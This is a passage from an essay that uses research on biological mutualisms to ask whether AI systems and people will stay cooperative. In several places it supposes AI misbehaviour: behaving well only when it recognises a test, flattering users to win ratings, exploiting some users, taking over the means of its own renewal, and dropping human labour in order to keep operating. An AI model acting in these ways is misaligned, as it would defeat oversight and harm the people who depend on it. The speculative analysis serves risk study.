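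Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, tested whether plants and fungi each favour their better partners. As MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes, they grew plants with a fungus that shared phosphorus readily and others that shared less. They gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a heavy form of carbon, then measured how much of that carbon reached each fungus's RNA. The plants had sent more carbon to the fungi that shared more phosphorus. The researchers also traced labelled phosphorus moving from the fungi to the plants, and found that the fungi increased their supply only to roots that provided more sugar. They concluded that the partnership is stable because both sides have some control.

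Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein had proposed in 1994 that biologists treat such partnerships as *biological markets*, in which each trader can choose among several partners, so the partners compete by offering better terms. The terms depend on supply and demand. If good fungi are scarce, a plant has to give more sugar for the same phosphorus, even if the fungi themselves haven't changed. Similarly, a second delivery company in the restaurant's town could bring down the commission.

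If having alternatives improves a trader's terms, taking away its partner's alternatives should improve them too. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2016) showed in a model that a trader can gain by making it harder for its partner to obtain a resource directly. Sometimes this maintained cooperation that would otherwise have collapsed. The restricted partner could end up better or worse off, so the restriction doesn't necessarily benefit it, even if the trade continues.

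### How much of a threat cheating is

Biologists who look for sanctions assume that cheating would benefit the cheat if nothing stopped it. The biologist Megan Frederickson argued in 2017 that mutualisms are not on the verge of breakdown and that true cheats are rarer than the theory assumes. On a strict definition, a cheat must leave more offspring than the average for its kind and leave its partner worse off than average. A bacterial strain that makes little nitrogen and multiplies slowly is a bad partner but not a cheat, and natural selection will tend to remove it even without sanctions. It isn't clear that Jandér and Herre's wasps are cheats by this definition.

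Researchers disagree about how often true cheats occur, even among the well-studied rhizobia. Porter and Simms (2014), in *Selection for cheating across disparate environments in the legume‐rhizobium mutualism*, measured selection on both partners in a natural population and found that it favoured cheating by the bacteria but not by the plants. Gano-Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Interspecific conflict and the evolution of ineffective rhizobia*, found strains that did almost nothing for their host and multiplied unusually well inside it. They also found that strains that helped plants less tended to be more common locally, and took this as evidence that selection favours cheats. Frederickson disputed this in a reply, *No selection for cheating in a natural meta‐population of rhizobia* (2020). A strain can be common for reasons unrelated to its effect on plants, such as surviving well in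 dry soil.

Evidence from other species is also mixed. *Community interactions among microbes give rise to host-microbiome mutualisms*, a study of a tiny floating plant called duckweed, found that microbes that did well tended to live on plants that did well. None of the strains clearly met the strict definition of a cheat. But *The Hole Truth*, a study of bumblebees that take nectar through holes they bite in flowers, notes that partners that give nothing back are found throughout nature, while researchers have identified relatively few convincing examples of sanctions.

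The sanctions hypothesis and Frederickson's view both predict that successful cheats will be rare, so we can't tell from their rarity alone which is right. The soybean and fig experiments show that some hosts impose large losses on partners that fail to cooperate, but not that every lasting mutualism needs such sanctions. If free riders are as common as *The Hole Truth* suggests, many partnerships can evidently survive some exploitation.

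### A model in which harming the partner harms oneself

Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, show how a partnership could last without sanctions or partner choice. In their model, one plant and one fungus trade with each other for ten rounds and can't leave. Both need carbon and phosphorus. The plant is good at gathering carbon and the fungus at gathering phosphorus, and whichever substance an organism has less of limits its growth. If the plant has size *X* and the fungus has size *Y*, then in each round:

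- the plant grows by the smaller of *αX* + *εY* (its phosphorus) and (1 − *γ*)*X* (its carbon);
- the fungus grows by the smaller of (1 − *ε*)*Y* (its phosphorus) and *βY* + *γX* (its carbon).

Here *γ* is the share of its carbon that the plant gives away, and *ε* is the share of its phosphorus that the fungus gives away. The numbers *α* and *β* measure how well each organism can gather for itself the substance its partner gives it, from 0 if it gets none without its partner to 1 if it gathers the substance as well as its partner does.

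Suppose the plant and the fungus both start at size 1, the plant can gather a little phosphorus (*α* = 0.1), and the fungus can gather no carbon (*β* = 0). Without trade, the plant grows by 0.1 in the first round and the fungus doesn't grow. If each gives away 40 per cent, the plant grows by 0.5 and the fungus by 0.4. If the plant gives only 20 per cent, it still grows by 0.5, because phosphorus limits its growth and the extra carbon doesn't help, but the fungus grows by only 0.2. In the second round the smaller fungus has less phosphorus to share, so the plant grows by 0.63 instead of 0.71. Giving less has slowed the plant's own growth, even though the fungus didn't punish it and kept giving 40 per cent.

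Grasso and colleagues simulated the evolution of *γ* and *ε* for 231 combinations of *α* and *β*. The populations could settle into a stable mutualism in 66 per cent of the combinations, and into a state that kept shifting between mutualism and parasitism in another 8 per cent. In the remaining quarter or so, no state was stable and one or both populations died out. One or both populations always died out when either partner could gather at least 95 per cent as much of its scarce substance as the other could.

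Extinction also occurred with most other combinations if the simulation began badly. The model allows *γ* and *ε* to be negative, meaning that an organism takes from its partner instead of giving. Taking carbon from the fungus doesn't directly help a plant grow, because the plant already has enough carbon, but it weakens a fungus that is taking the plant's phosphorus. Once both are taking, selection favours organisms that do more damage, until at least one population dies out. In other simulations, random changes led to extinction when there was little selection either way.

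Parasitism on its own was always temporary. Some populations began with one partner exploiting the other and then evolved mutualism, while others went through parasitism before going extinct. Parasitism was possible only if the victim could gather some of its scarce substance alone, since a completely dependent victim would die. These results are more reassuring than the history of Jeon's amoebae, but the model holds *α* and *β* fixed, so a partner can't gradually lose the ability to live alone, as the amoebae did.

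The model supports the idea that partners who need each other will treat each other well, as long as each has a single partner it can't replace. Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that having several partners might destabilise the mutualism, because each organism's success would depend less on any one of them. An AI system with millions of users likewise depends little on any one of them. It might lose almost nothing by exploiting a few, even if it would lose a great deal by ruining them all, so those few would need some other protection.

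### What a sanction needs in order to work

A sanction works only if the host can tell good partners from bad ones, can withhold something they need, and can stop them from getting it elsewhere. A soybean largely meets these conditions. It responds to how much nitrogen a nodule supplies, it controls the nodule's oxygen, and its bacteria, called rhizobia, have few other places to multiply. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* cites an estimate that more than 99 per cent of the rhizobia in a soybean field live in nodules.

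For an AI system, the host could be the developer, a customer or a state:

| Host | How it can tell good systems from bad | What it can withhold | How the sanction can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Tests and records of what the system did | Computing power, further copies, a place in the next product | A copy runs on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Customer | Results of its own use | Payment and data | Other customers keep paying |
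| State | Inspections, incident reports and court cases | Permission to sell, access to chips and power | The system operates from another country |

Telling systems apart is harder than the table suggests. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, point out that sanctions have to detect small differences if a slightly worse partner can gain by giving slightly less. A customer may notice a chatbot that refuses to work but not one whose advice is a little worse than it could be. Partners may also influence the signal the host relies on. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia* raises the possibility that some bacteria chemically manipulate the plant so that they thrive without helping it. GPT-4o's flattery had a similar effect on thumbs-up ratings, though nobody planned this. Unlike a bacterium,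 a capable AI might also recognise when it was being tested and behave well only then.

A sanction also has to affect the AI system, not only its developer. If a state fines a developer, the system loses nothing unless the developer changes it or runs fewer copies, which the developer may be reluctant to do. A fig tree saves resources by dropping an unpollinated fig, and a customer saves money by cancelling a useless subscription, but a developer that withdraws a popular but subtly harmful model gives up revenue. People are therefore likely to sanction useless AI systems much more reliably than harmful, profitable ones.

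Closing off an AI system's other sources of supply is the equivalent of the restriction that Wyatt and colleagues modelled. A developer can do this by preventing the system from copying itself to outside computers or earning money to rent them. Companies can do the same to their customers, for instance by making it hard to move records to a rival's system. Customers who can't leave can't withhold their business, even when the system is clearly failing.

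## Partners that reproduce together

A soybean needs to sanction its bacteria because they can do well while it does badly. Aphids face less risk from theirs. Aphids live on plant sap, which is short of amino acids they need, and *Buchnera* bacteria inside their cells make the missing ones. A mother passes the bacteria to her young before birth, and *Buchnera* can't live outside aphids, so her bacteria leave descendants only if she has young.

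In *vertical transmission*, a host passes a symbiont to its own offspring. In *horizontal transmission*, a symbiont spreads to other hosts by infection, as the soybean's bacteria do. The route affects whether a symbiont that harms its host can outcompete one that doesn't. Suppose a mild strain lets its host have 10 offspring, which all inherit it, and also infects 10 neighbours. A more harmful strain multiplies faster and infects 20 neighbours, but it weakens its host, which has only 5 offspring. If the strains can spread by both routes, the harmful one reaches 25 new hosts and the mild one 20. If they can spread only by inheritance, the harmful one reaches 5 and the mild one 10. Natural selection then removes the harmful strain without the host having to detect or punish it.

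### Experiments that changed the route

James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested this idea in *Selection of Benevolence in a Host–Parasite System* (1991). They used a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The virus slows an infected cell's growth but doesn't kill it, and when the cell divides, its daughters inherit the virus. New viruses also leave the cell and can infect others. According to the science writer Carl Zimmer, the viruses became much milder within a few dozen generations when Bull's team created conditions that favoured inheritance. Mild viruses lost their advantage when the virus could spread by infection. In *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999) let some viruses infect new cells every day and others only every eight days. The eight-day viruses harmed their hosts less but also made fewer copies of themselves.

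Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, ran a similar experiment on a partnership that is normally beneficial. The upside-down jellyfish houses algae, which it usually picks up from seawater. The researchers moved algae from parents to their own offspring in one treatment and between unrelated jellyfish in the other. The algae that spread between unrelated hosts became parasites. They multiplied faster inside the jellyfish and left them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew and reproduced less. But doing more harm also reduced the algae's own reproductive success, which may be why the wild partnership survives even though the algae spread by infection.

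Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, got a different result with a close relative of Bull's virus. Their virus made *E. coli* grow faster in the small wells they used. They transferred the cultures 20 times, each time adding different amounts of uninfected bacteria for the virus to infect. The infected bacteria that grew fastest at the end came from cultures where the virus could spread both by infection and through cell division, although more chances of infection should have weakened the mutualism. These bacteria had also improved more than bacteria that evolved without any virus. The same viruses harmed the original strain of bacteria, so the benefit depended on how the bacteria had changed. Where they added no uninfected bacteria, they could recover the virus from only 3 of 18 cultures.

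Inheritance may also matter for a different reason than the one the aphid suggests. In Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, the route matters mostly because it affects which symbionts share a host. Symbionts that a host inherits from its parent tend to be close relatives, while those that infect it from outside may be strangers that profit from each other's work. In the model, selection settles on symbionts that spend this share of their resources on helping the host:

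*x* = (*s* + *f*(1 − *λ*)) / (*s* + *f*(1 − *λ*) + *λ*(*k* − 1))

Here *λ* is the fraction of new hosts that get their symbionts by infection, *k* is the number of symbionts that start off each host, and *s* and *f* measure how strongly help improves the host's survival and fertility. Set *s* and *f* to 1. If all hosts get their symbionts by infection and ten strangers start off each host, the symbionts spend 10 per cent on helping. If half the hosts inherit theirs, the figure is 25 per cent. But if a single symbiont starts off each host, it is 100 per cent even when every symbiont arrives by infection. (The figure is so high because, in this model, helping costs a symbiont only its growth relative to others in the same host.)

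Observations from nature fit this more complicated picture. *The evolution of transmission mode* cites a count of 127 kinds of bacteria that live with hosts. Only 14 spread purely by inheritance, and of those 14, 11 were mutualists and 3 were parasites. Many mutualists spread by infection, and *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* lists root fungi, gut microbes and the glowing bacteria that live in squid among them.

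Inheritance aligns a symbiont's interests only with those of the offspring that pass it on, so a symbiont that spreads only by inheritance can still be a parasite. Only daughters pass on *Wolbachia*, the bacterium that the wasp *Asobara tabida* needs to make eggs. In some other insects, *Wolbachia* kills the sons, which doesn't reduce its spread and leaves more food for their infected sisters.

### Mitochondria and decaying partners

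Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another microbe well over a billion years ago. They have since lost most of their genes, many of which moved to the host's nucleus. A human mitochondrion contains more than a thousand kinds of protein, but its own DNA encodes only 13. The nucleus encodes the rest, including the enzyme that copies the mitochondrion's DNA. The cell can also digest mitochondria that work badly. Mitochondria are now in nearly every animal, plant and fungus, but they can't live or reproduce without the host's genes.

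Even this partnership has conflicts. Most flowering plants pass on their mitochondria through seeds but not pollen. Some mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen, which lets it put more resources into seeds. The mitochondria lose nothing, but the plant loses one of its two ways of having offspring. Many plants have evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

Hosts can also suffer from the arrangement, which Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, call an evolutionary rabbit hole. A mother insect passes on only a small sample of her bacteria, so a slightly damaged strain can take over by chance. Bacteria sealed inside an insect also rarely meet others that could supply a working copy of a lost gene. Over millions of years, their genomes decay. *Nasuia*, which lives in leafhoppers, has about 112,000 letters of DNA, compared with 4.6 million in *E.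 coli*. The insect cannot live without its bacteria, so it has to cope with their faults. In some aphids, *Buchnera* is missing one letter of DNA near a gene that helps it survive heat, and a few hours of heat early in life can leave the aphid almost unable to reproduce.

The small samples and isolation that cause this decay also make inherited symbionts cooperative in the model by Leeks and colleagues. Hosts can sometimes replace a decaying symbiont. Several Japanese cicadas have replaced one of their old bacteria with a fungus descended from cicada parasites.

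At least one organism has lost its mitochondria entirely, even though its ancestors had reproduced together with them for more than a billion years. *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (Karnkowska et al., 2016) describes *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, using a strain from the gut of a chinchilla. The gut has little oxygen, and the organism can get its energy without mitochondria, but its ancestors would still have needed them to help assemble iron-sulphur clusters, which many proteins require. At some point the lineage acquired bacterial genes that do this job elsewhere in the cell. The mitochondria were then no longer essential, and the lineage lost them.

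### Domestication

People reproduce together with some of their partners too, in the sense that they decide which animals breed. Cattle, like farm chickens, have multiplied under this arrangement. There are more than a billion cattle, while the last of their wild ancestors, the aurochs, died in Poland in 1627. The farmer's and the cow's interests are aligned to the extent that the farmer needs her to stay alive, have calves and give milk, but they differ over how long she lives once her milk declines and what happens to a bull calf.

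A partner that controls the other's breeding can also change the other's traits. Adult silk moths can no longer fly, and they depend on people to bring them together to mate. *Proportion of litters of purebred dogs born by caesarean section* (Evans and Adams, 2010) found that 86 per cent of British bulldog litters needed the operation. Most people who buy bulldogs are fond of them, and nobody set out to breed a dog that can't give birth unaided. But breeders selected for a large head, and vets performed the caesareans that allowed this breeding to continue.

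If AI controlled human reproduction, it would have a reason to keep people in existence and make them better at whatever it needed from them. It might favour people who were easy to manage or cheap to feed. It would have no reason to preserve abilities it didn't use, and people who had lost those abilities would find it harder to leave. They might be content, since a breeder can also select for contentment. I doubt that AI would breed people, though, because a human generation takes over 25 years, and it would be much quicker to train people or choose among those who already exist.

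At present, AI is the domesticated partner, because developers decide which models to copy, alter or discontinue. This gives people a lot of control over AI, but they can control a partner's reproduction without sharing its fate, as when a farmer loses a herd and buys another.

### How far people and AI share a fate

Unlike a mitochondrion, which dies with its cell, an AI model can outlast its users. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Its developer can copy the file to another continent, retrain it, or store it for ten years and then run it again, whether or not any particular family has children. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model's users lived on, and if they had all died first, the file would have been unaffected.

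People and AI share infrastructure. A long blackout would shut down hospitals and data centres alike, so both benefit from a reliable grid. But they compete for electricity when it is scarce, and a data centre with its own power station has less stake in the shared grid.

Some disasters would also harm both humans and AI systems. A nuclear war would kill people and destroy the factories that make chips. A pandemic would kill people and leave the chips intact, so it would harm AI only by removing the workers who keep it running. A severe solar storm might damage electrical equipment without directly hurting anyone. An AI that looked after its own future would therefore have good reason to help prevent a nuclear war, and a reason to help prevent a pandemic for as long as it needed the workers.

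Lo and Zhao find a similar limit in their model. When AI systems can't recover from failures on their own, a shrinking human population also weakens AI, which under the model's assumptions stops AI from driving people to extinction. People may still do badly, and the protection can disappear once AI can restore itself.

Even if AI systems depended completely on humanity, many unrelated systems would share the same host. A system that gave up resources to help people would also be helping its competitors, as happens when unrelated symbionts share a jellyfish. Shared fate with humanity as a whole therefore gives an AI system a much weaker incentive to help people than *Buchnera* has to help its host, unless there is only one AI system or people help some systems and not others.

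### Humans and AI as a single individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed that humans and AI could merge. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they compare the growing dependence between people and AI to the origin of the complex cell, when two microbes became one organism. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes their scenario as one in which people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information. They point to early signs, including AI's influence on whom people meet, what jobs they get and what they learn. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they think it is hard to predict whether such a merger would be adaptive, and want people to steer it in a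 way that preserves human agency.

Here, "individual" means a unit on which natural selection can act, such as a bee or a whole bee colony. Even an inseparable person and AI would form an individual only if such pairs differed from each other, produced new pairs that resembled them, and produced more or fewer of these depending on how they differed.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests a simple way to meet these conditions. A law could require everyone to have an AI device and require parents to copy the contents of their own device to a new one for each child. People already do a little of this when they hand down a phone with the apps still on it. The devices would depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people depend on the devices.

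An experiment with bacteria supports the claim that an outside rule can make partners succeed or fail together. Rainey's colleagues started 60 small communities with equal numbers of two strains, one glowing red and the other green. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose which communities to keep at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, both strains survived. Rainey expects the strains to evolve ways of staying together without the rule, and cites models in which this happens.

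The 35 rounds took 70 days, but with people they would take more than 900 years. Throughout that time, a government would have to enforce the rule on every family, and AI developers would have to refrain from inventing anything better. People could become dependent on their devices much sooner, since that takes no genetic change, but without the long selection on pairs that is supposed to align the partners' interests.

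There are other reasons for doubt. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human societies may have gone through major transitions without becoming individuals in this sense. Rainey agrees that societies don't normally leave offspring societies the way a beehive leaves new hives. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt says it remains unclear how people and self-copying AI lineages could come under this kind of selection. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) points out that even a pair that evolved as a unit would need something more to think as one.

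*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) classes today's large language models as systems that persist and improve without reproducing independently. They can change how people evolve, but they don't form lineages of human–AI pairs. The paper treats businesses as more plausible candidates for forming lineages. Companies compete, but they rarely produce new companies that resemble them. If a company's routines and knowledge were all in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site, hire new staff and get a second company much like the first. Selection might then act on these companies, and they would tend to keep the employees who followed the system's instructions. This could happen within years and wouldn't require the employees to have children.

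Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that a merger between humans and AI would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable organisation. That is true of the whole, but its parts can be sacrificed for it. Cells in a human body routinely kill themselves when this helps the body, and a hand forms properly because the cells between the fingers die. Rainey is less optimistic, because the side that starts a merger may not end up in charge of it, and people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

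*Autogenic transitions in individuality* also describes cases in which something that arose inside an organism came to reproduce separately from it. Some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from one animal to another and have outlived the animals they started in by many generations. They still need hosts, but no particular one. AI models resemble them in that respect, though not necessarily in doing harm.

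### What a shared fate would require

An AI would be in *Buchnera*'s position only if it could continue solely through a particular group of people and their descendants. It could have no copies elsewhere, and its successors would have to derive from it rather than from a model the developer had retrained centrally. This dependence would also have to shape its behaviour, either because selection had acted on many generations of such systems or because the AI already wanted successors. An AI that didn't care whether it continued would lose nothing it valued by harming those people.

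No widely used AI system meets these conditions. The closest is probably a personal assistant that has built up years of notes about a family and that the parents could pass on to their children. But only the notes would depend on the family. The model that uses them serves millions of other people, and the developer will replace it long before the children grow up.

Developers also have little reason to build anything closer. AI is cheap to use largely because a company can train one model and sell it to everyone. A model confined to one family would miss what its rivals learned elsewhere and fall behind them, much as sealed-in bacteria lose genes they can't get back. Even if the arrangement worked, the AI would have an interest in the family having descendants, which is different from an interest in their happiness or freedom. Rainey also worries that a state or religious group could interfere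 with what parents pass on.

A developer could try to create a cruder version by building a model that stops unless people regularly renew its permission to run. If continuing to run served the model's goals, it would have a reason to keep those people alive and willing to renew. But it would have just as much reason to take control of the means of renewal so that it no longer needed those people.

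## What happens when one partner can do without the other

Many organisms have stopped needing a partner that their ancestors depended on. In their review *Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms distinguished three ways a mutualism can end: one partner becomes a parasite of the other, one abandons the other and lives independently, or one or both die out. They found few shifts to parasitism in the family trees of real species and more returns to independence, although theorists had mostly worried about parasitism.

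Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) mention examples of partners becoming parasites and of partners abandoning the relationship in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*. Most yucca moths pollinate the flowers in which they lay their eggs, but a few species descended from pollinating moths lay eggs without pollinating. These parasites can survive because other moths still pollinate the flowers. Some fungi that now live alone descend from fungi that lived with algae in lichens, and some flowering plants have gone back to relying on the wind for pollination.

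A partner can also switch to a different partner, which *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) treats as a separate outcome. If robots replaced the electricians who wire data centres, AI would depend on the robots instead, and the electricians would lose as much as if AI needed no wiring at all.

### How often mutualisms end

Sachs, Skophammer and Regus (2011), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, used a family tree of 350 bacterial species to estimate how often bacteria leave a mutualism. They knew how each living species affects its host, if it has one, and inferred the ancestral ways of life that required the fewest changes. For example, if one free-living species is on a branch of mutualists, its ancestors probably left a mutualism. They inferred 72 changes between ways of life across the tree. Only two led out of mutualism, one to parasitism and one to independence.

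They also looked more closely at 14 well-studied partnerships. In four, some of the bacteria had gone back to living alone, and the researchers found no case in which they had become parasites. All four involve bacteria that can live outside a host, such as the glowing bacteria in squid. None of the seven partnerships in which hosts inherit their bacteria had broken down. *Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum* suggests a reason for the difference. Bacteria that spend time in soil or water adapt to life there, which may make them worse at living with a host.

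A denser family tree gave a similar result. Sachs, Skophammer and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary origins and diversification of proteobacterial mutualists*, studied 405 bacteria, most of them from the large group that includes *E. coli*. They inferred that mutualism had arisen 38 times, 25 times from parasites and 13 times from free-living ancestors, and that mutualists had become parasites twice and returned to free living three times. A different statistical method gave six or seven shifts from mutualism to parasitism, still fewer than half the number from parasitism to mutualism.

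These counts are evidence against the view that mutualists turn parasitic as soon as they can, but they come from family trees of living species, which contain only lineages that survived. A mutualist that became a parasite and ruined its host might have died out soon afterwards, leaving no trace in the trees. Extinction rates are hard to infer from survivors, but the 2013 study estimated that mutualist lineages die out faster than they split into new ones. When Sachs and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer detect a difference between the rates at which mutualists become parasites and parasites become mutualists.

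The other weakness, which matters more for people and AI, is that these studies traced what the bacteria did and reveal little about hosts that dropped their bacteria. Bacteria that live only inside a host can't move elsewhere when the host stops needing them. The mitochondria of *Monocercomonoides*, for example, disappeared. People who fear that AI will stop needing them are worried about being dropped, so the behaviour of hosts is better evidence than the behaviour of bacteria.

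### Plants that gave up their root fungi

Werner and colleagues combined records of 3,736 plant species with a family tree to find out when host plants had completely stopped trading with the oldest and most common group of root fungi. The common ancestor of seed plants almost certainly had these fungi, and most of its descendants have kept them for more than 350 million years. They estimated that plants had abandoned the fungi 25 times, give or take eight.

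Nearly all the losses that lasted involved a substitute. Pines switched to a different group of fungi more than 200 million years ago. Other plants formed partnerships with nitrogen-fixing bacteria, caught insects, took nutrients from neighbouring plants, or grew dense clusters of fine roots that extract scarce minerals directly. Some plants have neither the old fungi nor a known substitute, but all of these lineages arose within the past 30 million years. Such plants probably tend to die out or regain the fungi. In the best-fitting model, plants without a substitute regained the fungi at about ten times the rate at which plants with the fungi lost them. A few may have a substitute that nobody has noticed, since one member of the cabbage family was found to get phosphorus from an unrelated fungus.

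Some plants acquired a substitute first and then lost fungi they no longer needed, while others lost the fungi first and survived because a substitute evolved in time. Root fungi are easy to misidentify under a microscope, so the researchers checked what would happen if a quarter of the records were wrong, and their conclusions hardly changed.

Plants rarely keep two partners that do the same job. Only 131 species in the data had both the old fungi and the kind that pines have. But many legumes keep the old fungi alongside nitrogen-fixing bacteria, probably because the fungi mainly supply phosphorus. A new partner therefore seems to endanger an old one mostly when both supply the same thing. If this is also true of AI, better robots would threaten the position of people who do repairs, but could make people more valuable if they supply something robots lack.

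Plants usually withdrew from the partnership gradually. *Mutualism persistence and abandonment during the evolution of the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (2016), a separate reconstruction using about 3,000 species, found that plants mostly passed through a stage in which they had the fungi only some of the time. Werner and colleagues found the same. The withdrawal was not always permanent. Grasso and colleagues point out that plant lineages have fairly often lost and regained the ability to form partnerships with particular kinds of fungi.

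The fungi seem to have survived. About 70 per cent of the plant species in the study belong to lineages that reliably keep their fungi, so fungi dropped by one plant could usually live on its neighbours. But the study tracked only the plants, and some specialised fungi may have died out unnoticed. Some of the fungi may also have become parasites before the plants dropped them.

### Acacias without elephants

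Ants that live on African acacias get nectar and hollow thorns to nest in, and they attack animals that try to eat the leaves. Palmer, Stanton and colleagues (2008), in *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores*, studied Kenyan acacias inside fences that had kept out elephants, giraffes and other large plant-eaters for ten years. The fenced trees offered their ants less nectar and less housing than trees outside.

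The ant species responded differently. One species that relied on the nectar became more harmful to its trees and lost many of them to a rival species that doesn't need what the trees provide. According to Denim and Tweed's *Trees ditch mutualist ants when herbivory stops* (2008), another species, which prunes the trees it lives on, did no worse inside the fences. The researchers suspected that the trees respond to pruning as they would to browsing, so pruning may have kept the trees providing for the ants even when there were no herbivores to defend against.

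Individual trees had adjusted to being eaten less by giving the ants less. This was not evolution, since ten years is less than one acacia generation. The adjustment served the trees poorly because the ants did more than protect them from large animals. Trees occupied by the rival species suffered more attacks from stem-boring beetles, grew more slowly, and died at twice the rate. The University of Florida's *Africa's biggest mammals key to ant-plant teamwork* (2008) describes the trees' reduced support for the ants as exposing both partners to other attackers.

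An office might make a similar mistake if it cancelled its night guards after a year without burglaries and the guards had also been reporting leaks. AI, or a company using it, might likewise cut support for people because it no longer needed the service it had been measuring. If those people had also been doing something it hadn't measured, the cut would be a mistake. It could perhaps be reversed, but that would be little comfort to people who had already lost their income. Unlike the acacia ants, people could at least try to point out what else they were doing.

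### Clover grown on fertilised land

A partner can also become less helpful when it is needed less. Legumes in fertilised soil can take up nitrogen directly, so they depend less on the bacteria in their roots. Weese, Heath and colleagues (2015), in *Long-term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less-cooperative mutualists*, collected these bacteria from plots in Michigan fertilised for about two decades and from unfertilised plots nearby. The bacteria from the fertilised plots had evolved to be less helpful, and clover plants grew 17 to 30 per cent less with them than with bacteria from the unfertilised plots.

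Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss in a follow-up at the same site, *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown between legumes and rhizobia*. After 33 years, they took 48 soil samples from six fertilised and six unfertilised plots. They mixed a little of each sample with water and added it to pots of clover seedlings, which grew for eight weeks without fertiliser. Plants that received soil from the fertilised plots grew 55 per cent less above ground than the others.

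The loss was larger than in the earlier experiment because whole soils differ in which bacteria they contain, as well as in how helpful each one is. Bedwell and colleagues found that clover's usual partner was only about a third as common, relative to similar bacteria, in soil from the fertilised plots. Seedlings were less likely to form nodules when this partner was rare. A plasmid variant that makes bacteria poor partners was also more than 28 times as common in nodules from plants given fertilised soil.

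The estimates are too imprecise to establish the researchers' claim that the rarity of good partners and the inferior plasmid each account for roughly half of the lost growth. The estimated effects on plant growth were 0.44 standard deviations for the rarity of good partners and 0.25 for the plasmid. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, but the plasmid's effect also fell slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

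It isn't clear that the clover withdrew first, because the experiment showed only the result after 33 years. The clover may have penalized poor bacteria less because it needed less nitrogen from them, but grasses may also have crowded out the clover, or other soil bacteria may have outcompeted its usual partner. Whatever the cause, the clover did badly when it again had to rely on bacteria for nitrogen. Bedwell and colleagues suggest that restoring the good bacteria might help, but the other bacteria now there could outcompete them again.

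This kind of decline could reinforce itself. If AI needed people less, whoever controlled the resources might spend less on educating them and keeping them healthy. People would then become less useful, which would leave even less reason to spend money on them. Unlike the bacteria, people could pay for their own schools and hospitals if they still had the money.

### Bacteria that escaped from a partnership

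In the acacia and clover studies, the partners needed each other less because somebody changed their surroundings. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a partner that ended its own dependence. The researchers used two strains of *E. coli*, each with one gene deleted, so that one couldn't make the amino acid isoleucine and the other couldn't make methionine. Both strains needed both amino acids, so each relied on the other to release the one it couldn't make.

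The researchers grew the pair for 20 rounds of two days each, or about 80 generations. After an initial period without stress, they kept 48 populations unstressed, grew 48 in salty water, and exposed 48 to a toxic chemical. Both strains survived throughout in the unstressed populations. The stressed populations shrank towards extinction, but 37 of those in salty water and 41 of those exposed to the chemical eventually recovered.

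In every population that recovered, the methionine-dependent strain had died out, and only the strain that had needed isoleucine from outside was left. That strain could now grow without it. It still lacked the original gene, but mutations had probably increased a minor side reaction of other enzymes, which then produced enough of a substance the cell could turn into isoleucine.

The bacteria also withstood stress when they didn't need a partner. Ordinary *E. coli*, which makes both amino acids, tolerated the same salt and the same chemical without declining. The dependent strains didn't decline either when the researchers supplied the missing amino acids. Bacteria that had recovered in salt did about as well with the chemical as those that had recovered with it, which suggests that they recovered mainly by overcoming their dependence, not by adapting to one particular stress.

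The losing strain was not unusually sensitive to stress, but it was outnumbered by about 2.5 to 1, so its partner had more chances to produce a useful mutation. The partner may also have escaped first because there were more ways around the isoleucine problem. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues expect that if both strains could easily become independent, either or both might survive.

The experiment used two versions of one species whose artificial dependence involved only a single gene, so we can't infer from it how quickly older partnerships would end. But it is an example of dependence that lasted until a crisis made it too harmful. Trade between people and AI might similarly continue for years because nobody has a pressing reason to end it. A war or pandemic that interrupted the supply of human labour would give developers, and any AI with the goal of staying in operation, a strong reason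 to find a way to do without that labour.

### What happened to American horses

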